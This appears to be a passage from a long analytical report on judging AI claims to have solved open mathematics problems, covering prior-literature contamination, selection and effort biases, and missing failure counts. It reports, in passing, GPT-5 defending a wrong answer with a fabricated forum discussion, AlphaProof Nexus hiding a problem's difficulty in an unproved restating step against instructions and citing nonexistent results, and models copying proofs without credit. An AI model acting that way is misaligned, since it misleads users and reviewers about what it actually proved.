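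Writing the problems in Lean doesn't remove this difficulty. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its system had resolved nine of 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say the nine statements cover seven problems, only four of which they count as unambiguously resolved. Part of problem 741 uses the word "density", which has three possible readings. The system disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and the third is still open.

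### From nine new solutions to five

Feng and colleagues once believed they had nine new solutions. The number fell to five as they searched the literature and showed the solutions privately to outside experts. They attribute the entire drop to earlier work they had missed, not to mathematical errors. Their experts found it harder to determine whether a solution already existed than to check that it was correct.

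Problem 1089 is to determine how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them, and how that number grows with d. For n = 3, the task is to find the largest set of points with only two distances between them. One set with only two distances consists of all points with d + 1 coordinates, where exactly two coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. Two of these points are √2 apart if they have a 1 in the same place, and 2 apart if they don't. The set has d(d + 1)/2 points, which fit into d dimensions because each point's coordinates add up to 2.

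A 1983 theorem by Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton shows that such a set has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. As d grows, both numbers divided by d² approach 1/2, so the true maximum divided by d² does too. Aletheia gave this argument for every n ≥ 2 and found that the limit is 1/(n − 1)!.

Feng and colleagues' experts eventually found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have realised that they had settled a question of Erdős. Aletheia's reasoning log contains no sign that it accessed that paper, but it has many references to the 1983 sequel, which has almost the same title. Feng and colleagues think the model was very likely reproducing something from its training.

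Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924 and so on, where the m-th number, C(m), counts the ways to choose m objects out of 2m. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal without using any number twice. Aletheia found infinitely many. The first is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49), which holds because C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924. For any whole number k from 3 upwards, C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

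GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, later found the same counterexample. It then turned out that the question was essentially Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. People had discussed the problem on a public forum, and one person called it "too easy". Both systems may have learned the trick from text like this, or they may have agreed because an easy problem tends to have one natural answer.

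### Auditing the literature

An audit of this kind takes time, and people who announce solutions have often skipped it or done it badly. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Feng and colleagues say their team made the correction, since Aletheia had already found the paper. Erdős had apparently forgotten his result, because he and Graham posed the problem three years after the paper appeared. Barreto, who said he had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to search the literature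 more carefully.

In January 2026, Tao wrote that for most of the Erdős problems AI tools had resolved by then, someone later found an earlier solution in the literature.

Bloom, Tao and others have also begun to post negative searches, notes that a language model looked for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Their own search suggests that these certificates can be unreliable. It covered every problem then listed as open, yet it seems to have missed existing solutions to at least five (333, 397, 591, 705 and 992) that came to light by the end of January.

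A literature search can show that a problem was already solved, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that it wasn't, so further audits can only reduce a count of new results. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty. In August, Quanta Magazine reported that the same study had four problems solved and nine found in the literature. The paper gives five and eight, and Quanta doesn't explain the difference.

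Like lists of Erdős problems, research papers can present questions as open when answers already exist. For *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) built a system that extracted open questions from 1,433 papers on functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, and tried to answer them. Of 709 results, the system labelled 140 as already answered in the literature and 116 as implied by known results, 36% in total. No one had reviewed these labels. The true share could well be higher, since Acuaviva and Acuaviva note that their literature searches were not exhaustive.

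Researchers have started to look for automatic tests of novelty. The simplest test, whether a theorem is missing from Mathlib, fails because it would count trivial theorems as new, along with published results that nobody has formalised (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026). *PriorProof* (2026), by N. Somani, scores a Lean proof by how unusual the results it relies on are, compared with an earlier version of Mathlib. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) objects that such a score doesn't measure how easily a search program could rediscover the proof. Somani intends the score to help experts choose which proofs to examine, and warns against using it to establish plagiarism or assign credit. The score also wouldn't help anyone find a competition problem on a forum.

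### Reproduction without attribution

Even a perfect literature search can't establish how a model reached its answer. For the three rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the source. But Aletheia could still have learned the solutions in training, which the logs would not show. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces someone's argument without credit and its users mistake it for a discovery.

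*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case that fooled two specialists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer with several faulty arguments, one of which relied on a forum discussion that never happened. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound on the number of checks. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that the bound was exact, and were very excited.

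They then learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof as GPT-5's. Once they knew about the paper, they put a fresh query to GPT-5 Pro, which identified it correctly. Evidently a model can make false starts before reproducing a memorised argument, although GPT-5's false starts had made it seem to be working out the proof as it went along.

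An AI system can copy from published work even when the problem's own solution is unpublished. The solutions to the problems in the second round of First Proof had never appeared online, but *Beyond Correctness* reports that the systems did better on problems that resembled a published result. In several cases they adapted an earlier proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it, which a human referee would have called plagiarism.

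### How much contamination is too much

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often leave out. The cases so far range from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques. Problem 333 is at the copying end, because a 1977 paper contained the whole argument. Complete answers to problems 397 and 1089 already existed, but nobody knows whether Aletheia reproduced them from its training data or derived them. Nobody seems to have written down an answer to problem 652, though one follows immediately from a published theorem.

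In January 2026 Barreto and Price got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. But Barreto says the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently that of the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Feng and colleagues recognised a classical idea in Aletheia's proof for problem 1051, but no particular argument that the proof had followed. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is even further from copying, because it used existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before.

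A result is no longer new to mathematics once somebody has published it, but it can still be evidence of an AI's ability if the model had to work the answer out. If Aletheia really derived its solution to problem 397, that is as good evidence of ability as solving an equally difficult problem with no published solution. Feng and colleagues separate rediscoveries from solutions found in the literature because rediscoveries seem to be better evidence of what Aletheia can do. But since nobody can confirm that Aletheia derived the answer, a careful examiner has to leave these cases out of the score.

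Problem 652 is more debatable. Feng and colleagues count it as one of their two full solutions, which is correct by the usual rule that no complete solution was already in print. But it is a weak test of original problem solving, because the main step was finding the right theorem, and Aletheia misquoted that theorem. If problem 652 were excluded, problem 1051 would be the only complete new solution from 700 attempts.

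Excluding every solution that uses known techniques would be too strict, because it would also exclude most human research. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A benchmark can enforce a rule about complete published solutions, but people who know the field have to make the finer judgements.

Such judgements can quickly become outdated. In January 2026 Tao saw a trade-off in the Erdős results between AI's share of the work and the novelty of the solution. AI systems working alone found short solutions that mostly used standard techniques, while the more novel solutions came from people and AI working together. OpenAI's unit distance result, four months later, did not fit that pattern.

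### Finding lost results

Finding a forgotten solution is still useful and takes ability. Mathematicians waste time on questions that somebody answered decades ago, as Sawhney did with problem 490. Bloom started his list partly in the hope that modern mathematics would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones, and finding existing solutions helps with that. According to a tally that Tao started, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding existing papers.

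The searches also required some mathematics. An ordinary search engine relies on matching words, and the paper that settles problem 515 is worded differently from Erdős's question. The paper is about a broad class called subharmonic functions, so GPT-5 had to recognise that Erdős's question was a special case. GPT-5 also helped Sawhney and Sellke confirm that the paper's definition was broad enough to cover that case. For problem 750, it found a theorem about a slightly different question and, by itself, supplied the short missing step to a partial result.

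These are real abilities, and the October announcement was wrong only in presenting them as the ability to prove new theorems. But Bloom's list is a poor way to measure them, because nobody knows how many of the 685 open problems had a published solution at the time, so the ten that GPT-5 found can't be turned into a success rate. A fair test of literature search would use questions whose published answers the examiners had already found, so that they could also count the answers a model missed.

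## How the choice of problems and the lack of earlier attempts affect success rates

Even when a problem is truly open and an AI system's proof is new and correct, the problem may have been easy. A lack of solutions is evidence of difficulty only if people have tried to solve the problem, and for most listed problems nobody has recorded how many people tried. A system's success rate on a list of open problems therefore depends on how much effort people had already put into them, as well as on what the system can do.

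### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 10% chance that any serious attempt succeeds, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that attempts are independent and that solved problems leave the list.

An easy problem remains unsolved after n attempts with probability 0.9^n, and a hard one with probability 0.999^n. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, then by Bayes' rule the share of unsolved problems that are easy is 0.9^n/(0.9^n + 0.999^n). Suppose an AI system can solve a fifth of the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

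| Failed attempts on each problem | Share of easy problems among those still open | The system's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 20 | 11% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The same system scores more than 80 times as high on the lightly tried list as on the heavily tried one. A much stronger system that solved 9% of the hard problems and a fifth of the easy ones would score 9% on the list with fifty failed attempts. Someone who saw only the two scores of 9% would wrongly think the systems were equally good.

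Whenever problems differ in difficulty, people tend to solve the easier ones first, which removes them from the list of unsolved problems. This holds even though real problems come in more than two kinds and attempts on them are not independent.

### Easy wins on the Erdős list

Bloom had criticised the use of his whole list as a benchmark before he helped to build one from part of it. He explains in his paper with Adamczewski that many of the problems AI systems had solved were obscure and "forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them", and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. These problems had seen hardly any serious attempts.

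Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers and partial results. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that, by August 2026, AI had solved three to five problems of the calibre he wanted for FrontierMath Erdős.

Tao gave a similar description in Wong's interview *The Edge of Mathematics*, dividing the Erdős problems into a small core of high-profile ones and a "long tail of very obscure problems". He said AI had been very good at working through the tail systematically and "knocking off the easiest".

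Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the Erdős Problems site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems were contributing much. Some of those changes came from rediscovering older solutions, but the number still suggests that many problems needed only a little attention. For example, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, left the first comment on the page for problem 1102 in October 2025. Erdős had posed the problem in 1981. Within weeks, van Doorn had made progress on it without using AI.

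Quanta Magazine attributes AI's success with Erdős problems mainly to their subject matter. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas. Bloom told Physics World much the same, and added that as far as he knew AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a more abstract field. The choice of field probably helps explain why AI solved Erdős problems before open problems in other parts of mathematics, but it can't explain why AI systems solve far more problems on some lists than on others from the same fields.

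The easy problems also run out. Aletheia attempted the whole open list in December 2025, and hobbyists have since tried many of the problems with successive language models. The remaining problems are still unsolved after those attempts as well as the human ones. A system that solves 2% of the list today has therefore probably done something harder than one that solved 2% a year ago. Nobody can say how much harder, because most people who fail don't report it.

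### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 statements

One project did report its failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs, run them through Lean and use the error messages to revise them. They can hand smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs so later attempts can build on the most promising ones.

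The team ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had put into the Formal Conjectures library by then, and stopped each search after 3,000 rounds if it had found nothing. It resolved nine statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. They belong to seven numbered problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those unambiguously resolved:

| Problem | Year posed | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Unambiguously resolved? |
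|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1970 | Two of its three parts | No, still open |
| 26 | 1995 | A variant that Erdős did not pose, whose disproof also settles his question | Yes |
| 125 | 1996 | The whole problem | Yes |
| 138 | 1981 | A variant that Erdős also posed | No, still open |
| 152 | 1994 | The whole problem | Yes |
| 741 | 1994 | Both parts, the first under two of the three readings of "density" | No, the third reading is still open |
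| 846 | 1992 | The whole problem | Yes |

Problem 125 illustrates the level of difficulty. One set contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and a second set contains the numbers that use only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The problem is to determine whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they do not. The proof uses places where a power of 3 is very close to a power of 4. The gaps in the two sets line up there and leave gaps in the sums, and repeating this at larger and larger scales makes the fraction as small as one likes.

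Nine out of 353 is 2.5%, but this is not the share of Erdős problems that the system can solve, because the 353 statements include separate parts of the same problem and variants of different strength. Volunteers had also chosen which statements to formalise, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody had selected them for mathematical interest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) raises a related objection to treating Aletheia's 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the 700 were open only in the sense that the site listed them as open.

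Little is known about how much effort people had put into the nine statements beforehand. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention several earlier papers on problem 12. Six of the nine date from 1992 to 1996, the last years of Erdős's life, so they may have received less attention than his older questions. That is only a guess without the dates of the other 344 statements.

The same team also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, most of which had probably received less attention than a typical Erdős problem. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of them, or 9%. The team told Adamczewski that these cost roughly $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. The success rate was more than three times that for the Erdős problems, at a fraction of the cost and in much the same fields, as the effort model predicts. This comparison is not a clean test of the model,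 because the two sets may differ in other ways, such as the length of the proofs they need.

Selection also affects a second finding from this project. Tsoukalas and colleagues built a much simpler agent that only alternates between writing Lean and reading the error messages. It solved all nine statements that the full system had already solved, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. Those nine therefore did not need the full system, but because the simpler agent was tested only on them, the comparison does not show how the two agents would compare on the rest of the list.

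The failed searches don't look like near misses. In a random sample of them, the system often left the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the team had explicitly told it not to. In other cases it relied on "established results" that did not exist.

### How curators estimate earlier effort

Benchmark organisers can try to choose problems that people have seriously attempted. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI sorts problems into four tiers of notability. To reach the lowest, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "Solid Result" is work that a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce routinely. A "Major Advance" would attract notice across a broad area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would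 interest most mathematicians. When more than one tier seems plausible, Epoch AI picks the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after an AI system had solved it.

Only the lowest tier's definition mentions earlier attempts. The other three depend on how many mathematicians would care about the solution. Important problems usually attract more work, but not always, and a minimum of two teams is low. In the illustration, 45% of the problems still unsolved after two attempts are easy.

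The contributing mathematicians' estimates of how many people had seriously tried each problem are more direct evidence. In the first batch, these ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. If each person made one attempt, the illustration would put the share of easy problems at 40% or more among those tried by 2–4 people and at 0.5% or less among those tried by 50–100. However, each estimate is only one expert's impression, and it counts a person who spent a weekend on a problem the same as one who spent five years.

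Epoch AI includes a problem that asks for a new record only if people have worked hard to beat the current one, and marks the problem as solved once an AI system beats that record. Mathematicians may care just as much about beating the new record, but hardly anyone will have tried yet. Epoch AI plans to keep testing systems on these new targets without counting them as official entries, because it is harder to judge how significant a second improvement is.

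Erdős left another clue in the prizes he offered, which ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought the problem was. But these were one person's guesses, made in advance, and a problem with no prize may have become central to a field after his death. Bloom did not follow the prizes closely when he chose his 68 conjectures. Many have large prizes, many have none, and he left out some open problems with large prizes.

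A problem's age is the easiest fact to look up about it and often comes first in a headline. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012. The simplest model they could not reject gives each open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved in any year, or an average wait of 100 years.

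If the rate were constant like this, a conjecture that had been open for a century would be just as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday, so its age would not indicate its difficulty. In the illustration, the problems that remain unsolved are harder on average after each failed attempt. The two can be reconciled because the Wikipedia list had probably lost most of its easy problems before anyone counted them. Hisano and Sornette note that a conjecture usually becomes famous enough for such a list only if it has resisted attempts to solve it or is important for some other reason, and that many conjectures solved within a few years or decades are likely to be missing. If only hard problems are left and each receives ten serious attempts a year, the illustration also gives a yearly rate of about 1%.

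The data can't show whether the rate is constant, because other curves that don't assume a constant rate fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the growing number of mathematicians essentially hides the true distribution. Their paper responded to an estimate by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland, which gave the P versus NP problem a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. That estimate was even more selective, because it used only the waiting times of 18 famous solved problems. Leaving out every unsolved problem makes waits look shorter than they are.

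Age is an even poorer guide on the Erdős list, where a question could go unread in an old paper for decades. Problem 1102 was 44 years old when van Doorn wrote the first comment about it.

### Problem 1196: many attempts with one opening

Problem 1196 turned out to be easier than its history suggested, even though specialists had worked on it. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Each number a in the set has the weight 1/(a log a), where log is the natural logarithm. The largest possible total weight is about 1.637, which is the total for the set of all primes. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the total cannot be much more than 1.

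Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, proved the statement about the primes in his doctoral thesis. He also tried to prove the 1966 conjecture but got stuck, like everyone before him, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. His best result was that the total can't be much more than 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history, gave the conjecture to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and the model produced a proof.

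*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner account of the method, which uses a random chain of numbers that starts at 1 and increases without end, with each number dividing the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. If the chain passes through every large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), these probabilities nearly equal the weights, and the conjecture follows.

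The difficulty is finding a chain with these probabilities. The chain is easier to describe going downward, where each step divides the current number by a randomly chosen prime power. A power of the prime p has probability log p divided by the logarithm of the current number. From 12, one can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The rule is old in number theory, but nobody seems to have applied it to primitive sets since Erdős's first paper on the sums in 1935.

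Earlier work had, in effect, used a different chain, which always removes the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues find this chain implicit in much of the literature from 1935 onwards and explain why it was a poor choice. An argument that uses only the largest prime factor can't bring the bound below about 1.78, because some sets satisfy the weaker condition and come close to that total. Lichtman reached 1.399 by also using the second-largest prime factor. He considered continuing to the third and beyond, but the calculations became very complicated.

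Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In the illustration, attempts fail independently, but here they did not. In the extreme case, fifty people all start with the same unworkable idea, and their fifty failures are no more evidence that the problem is hard than one failure would be. The share of easy problems is then 47%, as it is after one failure, rather than the 0.5% that remains after fifty independent failures.

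The research firm Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on Erdős Problem #1196 ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. A commenter on Bloom's page about the problem skimmed the results and reported that eight of the runs claimed a proof, taking between 37 and 67 minutes. Almost all of the runs used some form of random chain, though none emphasised the particular rule that Price's run had found. If the proofs are sound, GPT-5.4 Pro solves the problem most of the time, whereas the same commenter had earlier suspected that it got lucky once in thousands of tries.

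Even an accurate count of attempts can therefore mislead, and it would be better to count the different approaches people had taken. This is hard to do. In this case, specialists found it easier to agree that everyone had started the same way than to say what that way was. The commenter first blamed a habit of moving the problem into a continuous setting, but another mathematician objected that Erdős's original argument did not do this. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives another version, in which people had started by restating the problem in terms of probability and GPT-5.4 Pro had not.

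The solution to an easy problem can still be valuable. The new method also settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, told Castelvecchi that this solution was "reasonably interesting".

### The curator's taste

When an expert picks the problems, the list also reflects the expert's interests. Bloom chose the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős because he thought a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Adamczewski and Bloom call this "a very personal and subjective judgement" and acknowledge a heavy bias towards subjects that both Erdős and Bloom like.

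Seven of the 68 conjectures are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if a single new idea solved all seven, but they can't rule it out, and such an idea would raise a system's score by 10 percentage points. The three conjectures about colouring the plane are more closely related. If a system proved that the answer is 5, it would also disprove 6 and 7, and would gain 4 points for one theorem. Because some of the problems are related, we learn less from a score on this list than from a score on 68 unrelated problems.

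Success rates also depend on when the problems are selected. Bloom chose from the problems that were still open in August 2026, after people had spent many months trying AI systems on the problems on his site. Those systems had probably already solved any problem they could solve easily, so the scores of older models are lower than they would have been on a list drawn up a year earlier. If Bloom had also included the three to five problems of similar calibre that AI had already solved, his selection would have had 71 to 73 conjectures, and AI systems would together have solved 4% to 7% of them before the benchmark began. No single system achieved that under controlled conditions, so the figure can't be compared with a benchmark score.

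### Lists that are too hard

A list of famous problems avoids easy wins, but it can hide real progress. Suppose the system in the illustration improves from solving one fifth of the easy problems to solving two fifths. Its score rises from 9% to 18% on the lightly tried list and from 0.1% to 0.2% on the heavily tried list. If the heavily tried list has 68 problems, the system will most likely solve none of them before or after the improvement.

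GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero on Bloom's selection. On the integer-sequence conjectures, in tests with somewhat smaller budgets, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the full set and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a subset of 100. Someone who looked only at the zeros would conclude that neither model could do original mathematics, and could not tell which was better. When a later model solved a few of the famous problems, the improvement would look sudden.

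A collection can include problems at several levels, as FrontierMath: Open Problems does with its four tiers. But if its organisers reported a single percentage solved across all levels, that figure would be open to the same criticism Bloom made of the full Erdős list. The results are easier to interpret if they report each tier separately, along with how many people had tried its problems.

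## Announced solutions without the number of failures

Most public evidence about AI and open problems comes from people who succeeded. The Google DeepMind teams behind Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus published how many problems they had tried, but more often people tell nobody when an AI system fails to solve a problem. This causes reporting bias, which means that the published results are not a fair sample of all the results.

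In a January post on the social network Mathstodon, Tao (2026) called the underreporting of failures one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. People whose tool makes no real progress have little reason to report it, he wrote, and if they do, the news is less likely to spread. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covered the warning along with Neel Somani's use of GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, which Tao thought was perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open problem. Tao used a public collection of recorded attempts to estimate the true success rate on Erdős problems at about one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that rate would still produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough to keep AI successes in the news for weeks.

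In the essay based on his congress lecture, Tao restates the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. The claim can't be tested until someone specifies each "some". Announcements usually specify the task but often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power and the human help. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems, so we don't know when models first became able to prove these results.

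### The arithmetic of missing attempts

If an announcement mentions only that an AI system solved ten problems, readers can't tell whether it tried 20 or 1,000. A mathematician with one particular problem could reasonably hope for help from a system that solved half of the problems it tried, but probably not from one that solved 1%.

The number of attempts at each problem matters too. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

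| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A system that almost always fails can therefore solve a problem if its users try enough times. But attempts are not independent, because some problems are beyond a model however often it tries. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. One attempt at each problem still solves 5% of them on average, but 20 attempts at each solve 44%, instead of the 64% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. Further attempts can never raise the score above half. The formula therefore can't convert a score from many attempts into a score from one, so whoever ran the test has to publish both.

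Many users trying the same list of problems have the same effect as one user trying many times. If 2,000 people each gave a chatbot ten of the roughly 650 open Erdős problems, and each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, about 20 of the 20,000 attempts would succeed. Only the successful users would post their results. Readers would see 20 successes, each from a single prompt, and might conclude that the model usually solves such problems when it fails 99.9% of the time. These numbers are invented, but something like this has been happening. Scientific American reports that activity on Bloom's site "skyrocketed" after GPT-5's literature search in October 2025. Nobody has recorded how many attempts people have made since.

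Rerunning the model on a solved problem can show whether the original success was lucky, as Arb Research's reruns did for problem 1196. But reruns measure p for only that problem. They don't show how many other problems people tried with the same model, or how those attempts went.

### Choosing, prompting and filtering

People can also raise p, and an announcement may not show how much they did. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and a model that picks the right one can finish the proof 10% of the time. If the model chooses at random, its chance of success is 1%. A prompt that names the right approach raises that to 10%, about the same as the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts without the hint. Adamczewski and Bloom think mathematically sophisticated users were probably involved in the announced results, and note that the prompts and conversations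 behind them had not been published.

A prompt can steer a model even if it contains no mathematics. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a prompt given to Claude in Anthropic's search for cryptographic weaknesses, which includes the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that someone had already steered Claude away from easy findings.

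An expert can also pick the problems that look ready to be solved, or sort the good answers from the bad ones. Sorting can take a lot of work, as it did with Aletheia's answers. Lean can now do part of this work, but somebody still decides which correct results to announce.

### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes work on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and quantum games, among other subjects, and solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. OpenAI disclosed more than usual. It gave a cost, supplied a Lean proof for each result, and explained that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. It also released the model's account of how it found each proof.

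OpenAI did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. Willison pointed this out the same day and also asked for the prompts. Noam Brown of OpenAI then confirmed, "And yes we did try other major problems without success" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could have used far more computing power.

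Three weeks later, the mathematician Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), reported a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that the team had tried "something like 500 problems". That would be a success rate of 2%. Calegari didn't know how much of an insider the source was, but wrote that the figure was within the range he had expected. The number of successes is uncertain too, because a reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results. If so, the rate was higher than 2%, and OpenAI's own word "selection" is consistent with this.

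OpenAI's published cost estimate is ambiguous and covers only the successes. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to be a total for all ten, but Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. If the rumour that OpenAI tried 500 problems is right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $10,000 per solution on the first reading and up to $100,000 on the second.

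The announcement also left out any comparison with other models. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable and reported after 24 hours that it had solved five. He described the runs as fully autonomous, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group, and thezvi agreed, saying OpenAI should at least have tried its older model Sol with a similar budget.

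Fable's solving five out of ten problems does not mean that it was better than Astra, which solved ten out of perhaps 500. Alpöge knew that another AI had just solved every problem on his list, while OpenAI had to find those ten among many that Astra could not solve. Knowing that an AI can solve a problem helps people decide where to use their computing time, even if the model is never told. The comparison does suggest that, for some of the August results, having someone ask the question mattered more than having a new model.

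An earlier failure also became public after the August release. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of the result on quantum games in 2016. After OpenAI's announcement, he mentioned that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and that it had not made much progress. Yuen might never have mentioned the GPT-5.5 attempt if Astra had failed too.

### The October release and its 4,000 problems

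On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted 722 papers into 372 groups and this time said how many problems it had given the model, which was about 4,000. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results.

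Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release and described it as 372 solved problems out of 4,000. That is 9.3%, but their own breakdown shows that it is not the rate of complete solutions:

| Outcome, by OpenAI's account | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
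| Special cases solved | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof supplied | 42% | 156 | 3.9% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Leech and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Four days is a short time to check 722 papers, so these counts were likely to grow.

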